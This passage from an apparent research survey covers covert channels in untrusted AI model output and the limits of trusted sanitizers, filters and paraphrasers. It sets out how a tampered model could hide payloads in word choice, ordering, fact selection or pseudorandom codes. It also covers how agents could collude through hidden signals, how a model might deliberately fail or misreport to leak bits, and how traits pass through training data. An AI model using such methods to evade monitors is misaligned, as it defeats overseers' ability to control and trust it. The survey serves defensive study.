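A sanitizer could usually delete every comment from a program without changing what the program does. However, programmers who maintain the code still need the comments. A trusted model could write new ones by reading the code, but it couldn't recover a reason that the code doesn't contain, such as "the supplier sends these dates in local time". If the sanitizer keeps such reasons, the untrusted model can hide information in its choice of which ones to give.

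The order of a list can carry hidden information. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, enough to encode any four-digit PIN, and ten items can carry 21.8 bits. For a shopping list, the sanitizer can remove all the information hidden in the order by sorting the items alphabetically. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) describes a monitor that puts the fields of structured data into a standard order before it does any riskier rewriting. But sorting would ruin the steps of a recipe or a ranking of job candidates. Checking the order of the ranking would mean judging the candidates again.

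A model can also leak information through its choice of which true facts to mention. If it picks five of twelve relevant facts for a summary, it has 792 choices, enough to encode 9.6 bits, and every version is accurate. A sanitizer that sees only the summary can't restore the facts that the model left out. With the source document, it could include all twelve or choose five itself, but it would then be doing much of the summarizing. The model can also hide information in how it presents the facts. In one of the codes that Anwar and colleagues tested on loan applications, the same education and job appeared as strengths or weaknesses depending on the applicant's nationality.

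*Numerical precision* is easier to handle if the user can say how much is necessary. Suppose the true figure is $11,457 and an error of up to $50 doesn't matter. A tampered model can report any of 101 whole-dollar amounts, which lets it hide up to 6.7 bits. If the sanitizer rounds to the nearest hundred, only $11,400 and $11,500 remain, which leaves one bit. The sanitizer could remove that bit too by computing the figure from the original data. Without clear instructions, a rewriter may blur numbers that matter. When Anwar and colleagues asked a model to rewrite loan summaries aggressively, it changed "$11,457" to "more than $11,000" in one case. In another, it described annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, a twelvefold error.

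Someone has to decide what a text is for before a sanitizer can separate its content from its form. For ciphertexts, encryption standards define that purpose in advance.

### Measuring what the recipient gains

Counting bits treats all payloads of the same size alike, whether or not they are useful. Anwar and colleagues instead measure how much the text helps an informed recipient with a particular task, and compare that with how much it helps a trusted reader they call the Sentinel.

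Let U be the best average score that a reader can achieve on the task. The text's value to that reader is

G = U(with the text) − U(without the text).

The *steganographic gap* is the recipient's G minus the Sentinel's. Dividing it by the recipient's G gives a normalized gap, which is 1 when only the recipient benefits, 0 when both benefit equally, and can be negative when the Sentinel benefits more.

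In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track coin flips using four code words, two for heads and two for tails. Reading the notes improved the model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. It improved the accuracy of a Sentinel that knew two of the code words by 37 points, so the normalized gap was 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a Sentinel that knew none of the code words.

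The gap can differ greatly between payloads of the same size. In the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues used six codes to hide whether an applicant was English or Welsh, a payload of at most one bit. The correct decision depended entirely on nationality, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70% of the time. The recipient got every decision right with every code, but the gap ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points.

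Part of that range came from how well the Sentinel understood the summaries. For a code that used uppercase or lowercase headings, its accuracy was only 48%, because the summaries were longer and more analytical than those it had trained on. When it first restated them in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65% and most of the excess gap disappeared. In another code, the summaries for Welsh applicants contained made-up risk categories that misled the Sentinel but not the recipient, so the large gap reflected a real advantage for the recipient.

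The two approaches also give different results for signals that anyone can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write positively about Welsh applicants and negatively about English ones. The tone revealed which decision to make, but the Sentinel could use it as well as the recipient could, so there was no positive gap. A count of bits would still include this signal. The count is more useful here for the firm with the email model, because a leaked PIN is no safer when everyone can decode it than when only one stranger can.

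Rewriting can therefore reduce the gap without removing the payload. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the coin-flip notes so that the Sentinel could use them while the recipient's answers stayed the same. This nearly eliminated the gap by making the hidden information public. The data-processing inequality doesn't apply to *usable* information, because rewriting can make information easier to use even though it can't create any. This helps a developer who wants to understand a model's reasoning but harms a firm that wants to keep a PIN secret.

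The gap's main advantage is that it focuses on harm. A watermark may contain many bits but produce no gap because they help nobody with the task, while a single bit that signals to another agent when to act can produce a large one. The gap can also reveal a perfectly secure code, which no statistical test of the text would detect.

Its main weakness is that someone has to choose the task. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, a payload exists that gives the recipient no advantage on any of them but a clear advantage on some other task. They also prove that a payload can be useless until the recipient learns something else. For example, a model could flip a secret bit if a coin it has seen came up heads. The recipient gains nothing from the altered bit until they learn how the coin landed, which lets them recover the secret. A test that leaves out the coin shows no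 gap. The limit of log₂ N bits also covers such delayed uses, because it doesn't depend on what the recipient does with the message.

A recipient that is being tested might also perform badly on purpose. Denamganaï avoids a separate test task by observing what an agent does in its normal work. The method replays a logged conversation with one message reworded and measures how much the recipient's action changes. It then subtracts the change in the action of an outsider who has the same role but doesn't know the code.

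Denamganaï tested this in a simulated market, where the first letter of one seller's messages signalled whether another seller should keep or lower its price. The measured difference was 0.59 with the code and between −0.10 and −0.01 in three kinds of market without it, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible difference. A monitor that read only the first seller's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. The test was easy because the experimenter supplied both the code and the messages.

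This method can't detect a payload in the choice of meaning, because rewording doesn't change the meaning and both agents act as before. It can therefore detect only the codes that an ideal paraphraser would remove. In the example with eight plans, it could reveal a code in the 40 word choices, but not one in the choice of plan.

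## Whether a weaker trusted system can clean a stronger model's output

A reverse firewall can re-randomize an ElGamal ciphertext with about as much arithmetic as the encryption took, without learning the message. The amount of work doesn't depend on how hard the message was to write. But a text sanitizer has to interpret a reply before rewriting it, and for a long legal argument, this may take much of the skill that went into writing the original.

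The trusted system will usually be weaker than the untrusted model, because a firm with an equally capable trusted system would have little reason to use the untrusted one. Computer scientists have proved several theorems about what weaker systems can't do, but most concern recognizing harmful text, which is a different task from removing a hidden payload.

### Any text could be a code for another

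*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes an early argument about a censor who judges each output by its meaning. If the censor forbids a text, he also has to forbid any encrypted version that the recipient can decrypt, because the recipient learns the same thing from both.

If the model can apply any reversible transformation to its text, and the censor doesn't know which ones the recipient can undo, then any output, even "The call starts at nine", could be an encoded forbidden text. A consistent censor therefore has to allow everything or nothing. Glukhov and colleagues note that a list of approved outputs would prevent unexpected ones but would make the model less useful. They also point out that a user can assemble a forbidden result from several permitted answers.

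By this argument, a censor can't certify a text as harmless by looking at it, because a payload depends on how the text relates to a secret. Choosing between "starts" and "begins" by coin flip removes any payload hidden in that choice, even though a censor still couldn't certify the resulting sentence.

### Messages that take time to open

Glukhov and colleagues' argument works only if the recipient knows how to undo the transformation. A later argument uses a *time-lock puzzle*, so the recipient needs computing time instead of this knowledge. Anyone can open such a puzzle, but only after a long computation that extra computers can't speed up. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced these puzzles in 1996 as a way to send messages into the future.

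The puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 at each step. The sequence begins 4, 16, 25, 9 and ends at 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 = 7 · 11, so they can reduce this exponent modulo (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which leaves 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly.

A real puzzle replaces 77 with a number hundreds of digits long that nobody else can factor. Solving it may require billions of squarings, but the creator needs only a few thousand multiplications. The creator can use the answer as a key to encrypt a message, which stays secret until someone finishes the squarings.

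The puzzle depends on factoring being hard. If someone found a fast way to factor large numbers, a filter could open the puzzle as quickly as its creator can, so this breakthrough would help the defender. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) asks whether assumptions of this kind will stay credible as AI gets better at finding attacks. Cryptographers have built newer puzzles on lattice problems, which might resist quantum computers.

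### Filters that accept or reject

Ball, Gluch and colleagues used time-lock puzzles to prove limits on filters in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). They published a revised version at the ICLR conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

The setting is an untrusted model with a filter on either side. A *prompt filter* accepts or rejects each prompt before it reaches the model. An *output filter* reads the prompt and the reply, then accepts or rejects the reply. A *mitigation filter* may also change the text. When AI agents send each other messages, one agent's output is the next agent's prompt, so a prompt filter can also serve as the trusted layer between them.

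In the proofs, a scrambled puzzle replaces the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words. The puzzle looks random, so the resulting text looks ordinary, much as in perfectly secure steganography. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this text from ordinary text, but a model with more time can solve it and find the hidden instruction.

In the table, an efficient filter is one that runs in polynomial time, so it can't break the cryptography.

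| Type of filter | Filters that fail | What the theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompt filter, if the sender and model share a secret key | All efficient filters | One-way functions |
| Prompt filter, if the model has a public key | All efficient filters | Public-key encryption |
| Output filter | All efficient filters, even ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and harm that takes very long to compute |
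| Mitigation filter for prompts, if the sender and model share a secret key | All efficient filters | A watermark that survives every permitted edit |

In the first row, "much faster" means that the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where t is roughly the number of steps the model takes on each token and ε is some number between 0 and 1. Ball and colleagues don't give a value for ε. If ε were 0.5, a model that takes a trillion steps per token could hide instructions from filters that take far fewer than a million. The theorem would not cover a filter that was only a thousand times faster than the model.

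The first theorem also gives a weaker guarantee than ordinary encryption. The filter's advantage shrinks as the security parameter λ grows, but it may shrink only as fast as 1/λ, which isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. The hidden instruction is also limited to a few bits, a constant multiple of log λ, so it amounts to a choice from a fairly short list.

The theorem about output filters is stronger because it allows the filter more computing time than the model. It relies on a measure of harmfulness that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This measure represents what happens when someone uses the output, and it may take exponentially long to compute. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The filter would therefore have to match the computing power of whoever uses the output,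 not just that of the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to the model's weights and computing resources comparable to the model's. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), Gluch describes the result as a resounding no to the question of whether outsiders can align a model without understanding how it works inside. The theorems prove that some models defeat every weaker filter, but not that any particular commercial model does.

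### Filters that rewrite everything

The theorems about accepting and rejecting don't apply to re-randomization, because it doesn't have to detect anything. In those proofs, the model or the user recovers the puzzle from the exact text. A trusted layer that changes the wording at random would prevent the puzzle from being recovered, even if the layer had far too little computing power to solve it.

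The mitigation theorem covers filters that are closer to a sanitizer. The theorem groups prompts into classes, and the filter can reject a prompt or replace it with any other in the same class, so it also covers a filter that rewrites every prompt.

The proof uses a watermark. The sender and the model share a secret key, the sender marks certain prompts, and the model misbehaves when it detects the mark. The mark carries one bit, because a prompt either has it or doesn't. If the mark survives every permitted edit, no efficient filter can remove it while letting the prompt through.

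The theorem covers a sanitizer that rewrites everything only if a watermark can survive the rewriting. If the sanitizer may replace a prompt with any text that has the same meaning, a surviving watermark has to be present in every text with that meaning. It therefore can't depend on the wording and has to lie in the choice of meaning, like the payload in the choice among eight office plans.

This kind of watermark needs a large number of possible meanings. Suppose prompts had only 16 possible meanings, all equally common. If marked prompts favored some meanings, a filter could detect the pattern after enough prompts. If they used all 16 equally often, a detector that sees only the meaning would flag unmarked prompts as often as marked ones. With an enormous number of meanings, the sender can choose from a secret subset, and no filter sees enough prompts to detect the pattern.

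Ball and colleagues prove the theorem only for edits to prompts, although they also discuss filters that modify outputs. The same idea applies to outputs if the hidden recipient has the key, because an untrusted model could watermark its replies. Their definition also requires classes that don't overlap, but classes in ordinary language do. Merging the overlapping classes may make them so broad that no watermark survives.

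No known watermark survives all edits, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge. Real sanitizers may still be unsafe, because a rewriting model tends to make certain kinds of changes and an attacker only needs a mark that survives those.

A weaker sanitizer can therefore remove every payload hidden in the wording if it understands the text well enough to preserve the meaning and chooses its new wording independently of the original. More computing power wouldn't help it remove a payload hidden in the meaning.

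### Removing a fault without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing something without detecting it to washing your hands. Soap removes germs nobody can see, and does no harm if there are none. The paper applies this idea to backdoors, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. Cryptographers had already shown that some backdoors are undetectable.

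Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. Suppose n is 100 and the user wants 30 + 45. The user picks a random number, say 62, and asks the program for 30 + 62 and 45 − 62. It should return 92 and 83. The user then asks for 92 + 83 and gets 75, the correct sum.

If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result, without ever finding out which questions the program gets wrong. With 101 repetitions, the correct answer gets a majority about 99% of the time.

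Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models that make predictions, provided the correct predictions are close to certain kinds of function, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Their security goal, *canonicalization*, is that the cleaned model should be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. This resembles the exfiltration resistance of a reverse firewall. To be useful, the cleaning must also take fewer resources than training a new model.

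A weaker system can therefore correct a stronger one when the task has enough mathematical structure. This relies on assumptions about the task, so it works even if the untrusted model is arbitrarily malicious. But there is no known way to split the request "write to this customer" into random requests whose answers combine into the right email.

Extra computing at the moment of use can also help a defender. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies defenders that must answer correctly even when an attacker chooses the questions. It constructs a task where a defender that does more work after seeing the question can withstand attackers that defeat every fixed model with a similar training budget. The extra work grows roughly with the square root of the attacker's computing power, so against an attacker using a trillion steps,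 the defender would need on the order of a million extra steps, times a factor that depends on the size of the task. The defender still needs about as much computing power as the attacker during training, and the proof requires several strong cryptographic assumptions.

### Ordinary inputs and short texts

The models in Ball and colleagues' proofs are artificial because someone has to build in the ability to find and solve the puzzles. A filter might work well on ordinary inputs even if it fails in the worst case. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived flaws have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole over $60 million from smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, by exploiting a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

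Ball and colleagues also tested two real filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and ShieldGemma 79%. When they disguised the prompts in several ways that required some decoding, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%. This supports the idea that filters struggle with text that takes effort to interpret. But both filters missed at least a third of the undisguised prompts for reasons unrelated to cryptography, so the experiment isn't a strong test of the theorems.

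If a model leaks a PIN inadvertently, as in Fairoze and colleagues' experiments, testing the sanitizer on typical emails may give a fair picture of the risk. But a tampered model can hide its payload in the replies that the sanitizer handles worst, so the sanitizer's average performance is a poor guide to that risk.

Short or restricted outputs protect better against these attacks, because all the theorems require text with high entropy. A reply that can only confirm one of 16 appointments carries at most four bits. The puzzle needs two large numbers, which take 4,096 bits at a common key size. At 1.3 bits per token, as in the earlier example with "The call", sending them would take about 3,150 tokens, far more than most emails contain. However, a recipient who shares a key with the model doesn't need a puzzle and can receive a PIN in 14 bits.

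### Rejecting what the weaker system can't follow

A firm could block every reply that its trusted system doesn't understand. This would stop some payloads that a confused rewriter might copy into the new text, but it would also block harmless work. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves a general limit of this kind for AI agents. If a gatekeeper runs only the programs that its finite set of rules can certify, it will turn away some safe ones. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a similar argument by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian that fixed policies either admit attacks that manipulate an agent's context or block legitimate requests.

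Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks a day, and its trusted system could do 900 of them as well as the stronger model. The firm needs the stronger model only for the other 100. If the trusted system can't follow any of those 100 answers and the firm blocks them, it loses 10% of its output but all the benefit of the stronger model.

The loss is smaller if the trusted system can follow answers that it couldn't have found. Suppose it has a 98% chance of understanding each step of an answer, independently of the others, and the firm blocks any answer with a step it doesn't understand. About 82% of ten-step answers get through, but only 13% of hundred-step answers. To let through half of the hundred-step answers, the trusted system would have to understand 99.3% of steps. Real steps aren't independent, and one unfamiliar idea may make a whole answer incomprehensible. Even so, the loss probably rises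 steeply with the length and difficulty of the work, which is where a stronger model is most useful.

The trusted system also has to detect when it can't interpret a step. If it misreads the step and rewrites it without flagging a problem, the customer gets a wrong answer instead of no answer.

Blocking replies that the trusted system can't clean also lets a tampered model leak one bit by deliberately making a reply too difficult, just as a program can by refusing to answer. The firm could send the trusted system's own answer instead, but a recipient who can tell that answer from the stronger model's would still receive the bit.

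## Rewriting text to destroy hidden messages

If the trusted layer can interpret a reply, it can rewrite the reply in different words, which may remove any hidden message. The best theoretical support for this comes from research on watermarks, since removing a watermark, which is a one-bit mark, is much the same task as sanitizing a text.

### A random walk through good answers

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark *strong* if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. They prove, under two assumptions, that strong watermarks are impossible.

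The attacker must be able to judge quality, using a function Q(x, y) that scores any reply y to a prompt x between 0 and 1. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes, such as replacing a few words, each with at least a fixed probability ε of leaving the reply as good as before. A series of such changes must be able to lead from any good reply to any other.

The attacker makes a random change to the watermarked reply. If the new version is at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps it; otherwise, the attacker returns to the previous version. Repeating this step produces a random walk among good replies.

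After enough steps, called the *mixing time*, the starting point of a random walk of this kind has almost no effect on the probability of ending at any particular reply. These probabilities depend on how the attacker makes changes and judges quality, but not on the watermark's secret key. The final text is therefore like one written without the key, and a useful detector must rarely flag such texts. A detector with a 10% false-positive rate misses the final text about 90% of the time.

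The simplest version of the theorem guarantees half of that, or 45%, because it assumes the walk works only when the original reply is of at least median quality. The attacker has to try a number of changes proportional to the mixing time divided by ε, but doesn't need to know which watermark the model uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama2-7B with three kinds of watermark. T5-XL, a weaker model, replaced short passages while other models checked the quality. For one common watermark, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above normal to 1.6, just below the usual threshold. GPT-4 then compared each rewrite with its original on a scale from −1 (original much better) to +1 (rewrite much better). The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, slightly favoring the originals. When T5-XL wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 rated Llama's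 version much better every time. The attack therefore removed the watermarks and kept most of the text's quality, even though T5-XL couldn't write text that good by itself.

### From watermarks to payloads

The same argument works for longer payloads. If the final text has nearly the same distribution whatever the starting text was, it reveals almost nothing about a payload in the starting text.

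Suppose a reply hides 40 bits in 40 choices between two synonyms. At each step, the trusted layer picks one of the 40 places at random and flips a coin to decide which synonym goes there. After 40 steps, each place has a 36% chance of being untouched, and about 3.9 bits of hidden information remain. About 0.2 bits remain after 100 steps, and about 0.001 after 200.

However, Zhang and colleagues' walk preserves a text's quality but not necessarily its meaning. They stress that their attacker can replace an essay with a different one that would get the same grade. The firm can't do this with its email, because a well-written reply with the wrong time is useless to the customer. If the quality check also requires the original meaning, the walk removes only the information hidden in the wording, and the 3 bits in the choice among eight office plans remain.

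To remove those bits too, the walk would have to move among all eight plans, which requires small changes that lead from one plan to another without passing through a bad one.

The attack also leaks information about the original reply's quality, because it accepts only versions at least as good as the original, which limits where the walk can go. This leak doesn't matter for watermarks, but a tampered model could use it to send a bit by writing either an excellent reply or a mediocre one. A sanitizer can avoid most of the leak by using the same quality threshold for every reply.

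Zhang and colleagues also describe a thought experiment that limits the model's choice before it answers. If a prompt has N good answers, the user adds a condition, based on a hash of the answer, that each answer meets with probability 1/N. On average one good answer meets it, so the model has little freedom to embed a watermark. For the eight plans, a fresh condition would leave exactly one plan 39% of the time, none 34% and several 26%. But an untrusted model could falsely report that no good plan meets the condition, and the firm couldn't check this without finding the plans itself.

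### How fast real text forgets its origin

The theorem doesn't give the mixing time for real text. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) investigated this by taking two replies to the same prompt and running the random walk from one of them. They then asked a language model which reply the final text came from. If the walk had mixed, the model could only have guessed.

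The 4,555 tests used walks of up to 1,000 steps, with changes ranging from single words to whole documents. Llama-3.1-70B identified the right origin in 98.8% of them, and stronger models identified it in the rest.

The implications for a sanitizer are unclear, because two replies to the same prompt usually differ in both content and wording, and the test doesn't show whether the content or the wording revealed the origin. The customer wants to keep the content. Still, a firm can't assume that a few hundred small edits will remove every trace of the original text.

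Small edits may also be unable to reach every good text. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a prompt that asks for a story, with *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* as two good answers. Gradually editing one into the other would probably produce muddled mixtures along the way, which a strict quality check would reject.

The automatic judges of quality were unreliable too. The best one had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77.4% against human ratings. On average, the walks removed the watermark from 26.1% of texts, but this estimate fell to 10.5% when counting only texts that human reviewers found as good as the originals. The results varied widely with the watermark and the editing method. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one watermark in an estimated 49% of cases even after human review, while changing single words never removed a different one. The reviewers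 saw at most 20 texts for each combination.

The same edits would probably destroy a hidden PIN more reliably than these figures suggest. A watermark can spread its single bit over the whole text, but a four-digit PIN has to fit 13.3 bits into the same space, which leaves less redundancy for each bit.

### Codes that survive edits

A sender who expects rewriting can add redundancy to help the message survive. Ordinary error-correcting codes do this, but their regular patterns could give the message away. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced codes whose output looks random to any efficient observer without the key, while a key holder can decode the message even after errors. A language model can use this output in place of the random numbers that select its tokens, so the text looks ordinary, as in other secure steganography.

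Many of these codes use secret *parity checks*. Each check is a small set of positions that, before any errors, contains an even number of ones. A random string passes each check half the time. If rewriting flips each bit with probability p, a check on t positions still passes with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ.

If 10% of the bits are flipped and each check covers four positions, a check passes about 70% of the time. Over 200 separate checks, the recipient expects about 141 passes, compared with about 100 for unrelated text, a difference of nearly six standard deviations. Someone who doesn't know which positions belong together can't do this count.

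Deleting a word disrupts a hidden message more than replacing one. If the rewriter removes the first word, everything after it shifts, and the checks are applied to the wrong positions. Christ and Gunn's watermark can survive random deletions as well as substitutions, but a rewriter can choose which words to delete. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) addresses this by making each symbol secretly identify a position in the code, so the recipient doesn't need to know where the symbol stood in the text. This requires a large set of possible symbols, and therefore text with more entropy.

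Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*, built pseudorandom codes from zeros and ones that can survive edits. They use a randomized mapping that turns edits into substitutions. If two strings are k edits apart, their mapped versions differ in at most about k² places, with a probability that doesn't shrink as the strings get longer. The recipient applies the mapping to the received string and decodes the result with a code that tolerates substitutions. Because the mapping sometimes fails, the sender repeats the process in many blocks, and the recipient needs only one good block to detect the mark. The researchers then use this one-bit mark to build codes in which almost half of the bits carry a payload.

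These binary codes tolerate up to about n^(1−c) edits in a string of n bits, where c is a constant between 0 and 1, so the tolerated share of edits shrinks as the string grows. With c = 0.5, it is 1% for 10,000 bits and 0.1% for a million. A rewriter that changes a fixed share of a long text will exceed this limit. With a larger set of symbols, Huang and colleagues' codes tolerate a much larger share of edits. A code that uses 30% of its length for redundancy can tolerate insertions and deletions totaling nearly 30% of its length, which is essentially the best possible.

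The codes also work with a public key. A tampered model needs only that key to hide a message, so a firm that inspects the model's internals won't find the private key needed to read it.

*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that these codes can be used to make robust, undetectable watermarks, and that any such watermark implies a pseudorandom code that survives corresponding errors. Huang and colleagues note earlier proofs that codes tolerating a constant error rate can't, in general, be built from generic cryptographic tools alone. Their own codes rely on the assumption that certain noisy systems of equations are hard to solve. Robust hidden messages may therefore require stronger assumptions than fragile ones, which need only one-way functions.

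None of this contradicts Zhang and colleagues, because the codes guarantee survival only up to a certain number of edits, and a sanitizer can make more. A writer that receives only the meaning may keep few of the original words in place. The codes are a threat to rewriters that keep most of the text. They can also protect a payload that a model spreads over its choices of meaning in many replies, by correcting the occasional error when a rewriter misinterprets a reply.

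### Early experiments with paraphrasing

In 2023, Roger and Greenblatt ran one of the first careful tests of paraphrasing as a defense. They designed several methods by hand, most of them using GPT-4, for hiding a random string of bits in the answer to a question. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo then paraphrased each answer, and a decoder designed for the hiding method tried to recover the string. The questions were 256 general requests and 254 mathematics problems. One version of the paraphraser was also given the question and kept only the information relevant to it.

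Under the best conditions, no tested method got more than 3 bits per kilobyte of text past the paraphraser on average. At that rate, leaking a four-digit PIN takes about 4.4 kilobytes of text, or some 700 words, and leaking a terabyte of model weights takes about 2.7 petabytes. This is the highest rate measured, but it isn't a proven limit. The researchers deliberately left out methods that target weaknesses of their particular paraphraser, reasoning that a developer could train it to fix those weaknesses.

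Some text is hard to paraphrase. If an answer contains an unfamiliar acronym, for example, the paraphraser may be unable to determine whether it is real and has to leave it unchanged. Roger and Greenblatt suggest that a quality check could penalize answers that look suspiciously difficult to paraphrase.

They also argued from paraphrasing that models of that time probably weren't hiding useful steps in their choice of words. Earlier researchers had found that rephrasing a model's reasoning didn't make the model worse at mathematics and logic problems. The models in all these experiments are now several generations old.

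### Rewriting everything or only what looks suspicious

In a late-2026 experiment, Dimgba and Williams compared rewriting every reply with rewriting only flagged ones, tracking each payload through detection, rewriting and decoding. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B generated 160 replies on ten topics. The researchers then hid payloads in three ways: in choices between synonyms, in choices among the eight most likely tokens, and in invisible formatting characters. Before applying the defense, they confirmed that the intended recipient could decode every payload. The main comparison used the 104 replies that could carry all three kinds of payload.

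The rewriter was Gemma-2-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, less than a third as many as either sender. A separate detector scored each reply for signs of hidden information and flagged those that scored above a threshold. The table shows how many of the 104 payloads of each kind were destroyed and how many of 104 clean replies were changed.

| Policy | Token-choice payloads destroyed | Synonym payloads destroyed | Clean replies changed |
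|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite everything | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Rewrite above the sensitive threshold | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| Rewrite above the strict threshold | 51 | 1 | 1 |

The rewriter was the same in every row, so the differences come from the detector. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.99 at telling replies with token-choice payloads from clean replies, but only 0.73 for synonym payloads. Each synonym payload changed a few ordinary words and held only one to four bits. A fixed rule deleted the invisible characters from all 104 replies without judging the text.

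Dimgba and Williams also tried random rewriting, with three rewrites of each text. The synonym payload survived in 10 of the 312 random rewrites, compared with 1 of 104 for the deterministic rewriter. Randomness therefore showed no clear advantage, perhaps because the random choices still depended on the original wording.

In a smaller test with 48 replies, the sender learned after each of four rounds whether the whole payload had arrived. Against deterministic rewriting of flagged texts, a sender who could switch between synonyms and token choices delivered 19 bits in the last round, compared with 10 for a sender who never switched. The whole gain came from six of the 48 replies and wasn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

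A payload counted as destroyed if the intended decoder failed to recover it in full, so some information could have survived even in those cases. After deterministic rewriting, the decoder for token choices still returned 946 bits, but only 49.6% of them were correct, about what random guessing would give. Another decoder might do better, especially if it knew how the rewriter usually treats particular phrases. One synonym payload survived among only 104 texts, which is consistent with a true survival rate of up to about 5%.

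The hiding methods were also fixed in advance, so the test provides little evidence about a sender that designs its payload around the rewriter. Both senders were small, and a larger model might find choices that a 2-billion-parameter rewriter preserves. The firm could also use a larger rewriter, which would probably preserve facts better, but the experiment didn't measure the effect of either change.

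The least certain part is how much rewriting degrades replies for legitimate users. In the smaller test, the 16 clean replies that went through the rewriter had an average similarity of 0.960 to their originals, where 1 means identical. The average for all 48 clean replies was 0.987, but that includes 32 that were not rewritten. Gemma-2-2B both rewrote the text and computed these scores. No person checked whether the facts were still right, and a reply that changed "nine" to "ten" might well have scored highly.

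Dimgba and Williams also cite experiments in which some hidden communication between systems trained to communicate secretly survived paraphrasing. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting the messages between frontier agents reduced correct decisions from 158 to 72 out of 160 but didn't end their hidden communication. The rewriting also introduced errors. In 45 of the 160 messages, it changed the description of logs from available or awaiting review to under active review.

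### Traits that pass through training data

In all these experiments, a recipient decodes the message using a code that someone designed or that two systems developed. A model can also pass something on to another model without any agreed code.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on those numbers. The student then named owls as its favorite animal much more often. The same thing happened with other animals and trees, and when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning instead of numbers. Harmful behavior also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

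Neither AI classifiers nor people who read the data could reliably find the trait. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which trait they came from. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had missed some meaningful references. But if the numbers had contained references that any model could understand, a student built from a different model should have learned from them too, and in most cases it didn't. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably came from the same earlier version.

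A toy model shows why the teacher and student don't need to agree on a code. Suppose a model has two adjustable weights, a and b, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls depends on a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. The teacher prefers owls, so its a is 1 and its b is still 0, which makes the sum 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to imitate the teacher's numbers. Because the numbers depend equally on a and b, training raises both, say to 0.1. The increase in a gives the student a slight preference for owls, although no owl appeared in the data.

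In a different model, the numbers might depend on b and c, and the liking for owls on a. Training that model on the same numbers would change b and c but not a. The shared starting weights act as a code, which training uses to decode the numbers.

The general argument is similar. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J describe how the outputs change with the weights. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by about JΔ. One small training step that reduces the squared error changes the student's weights by

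ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for any training inputs, provided that both models start from the same weights and the step is small enough.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied two open models and found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the effect. Different models represent the same idea with different directions, which helps explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

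The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appears with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, but disappears when they train all the weights. It also depends on whether the test uses the same standard instructions as the training. With the add-on size that worked best, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers with those instructions and 13% without them, close to the untrained model's 9%. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT models that they trained through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method.

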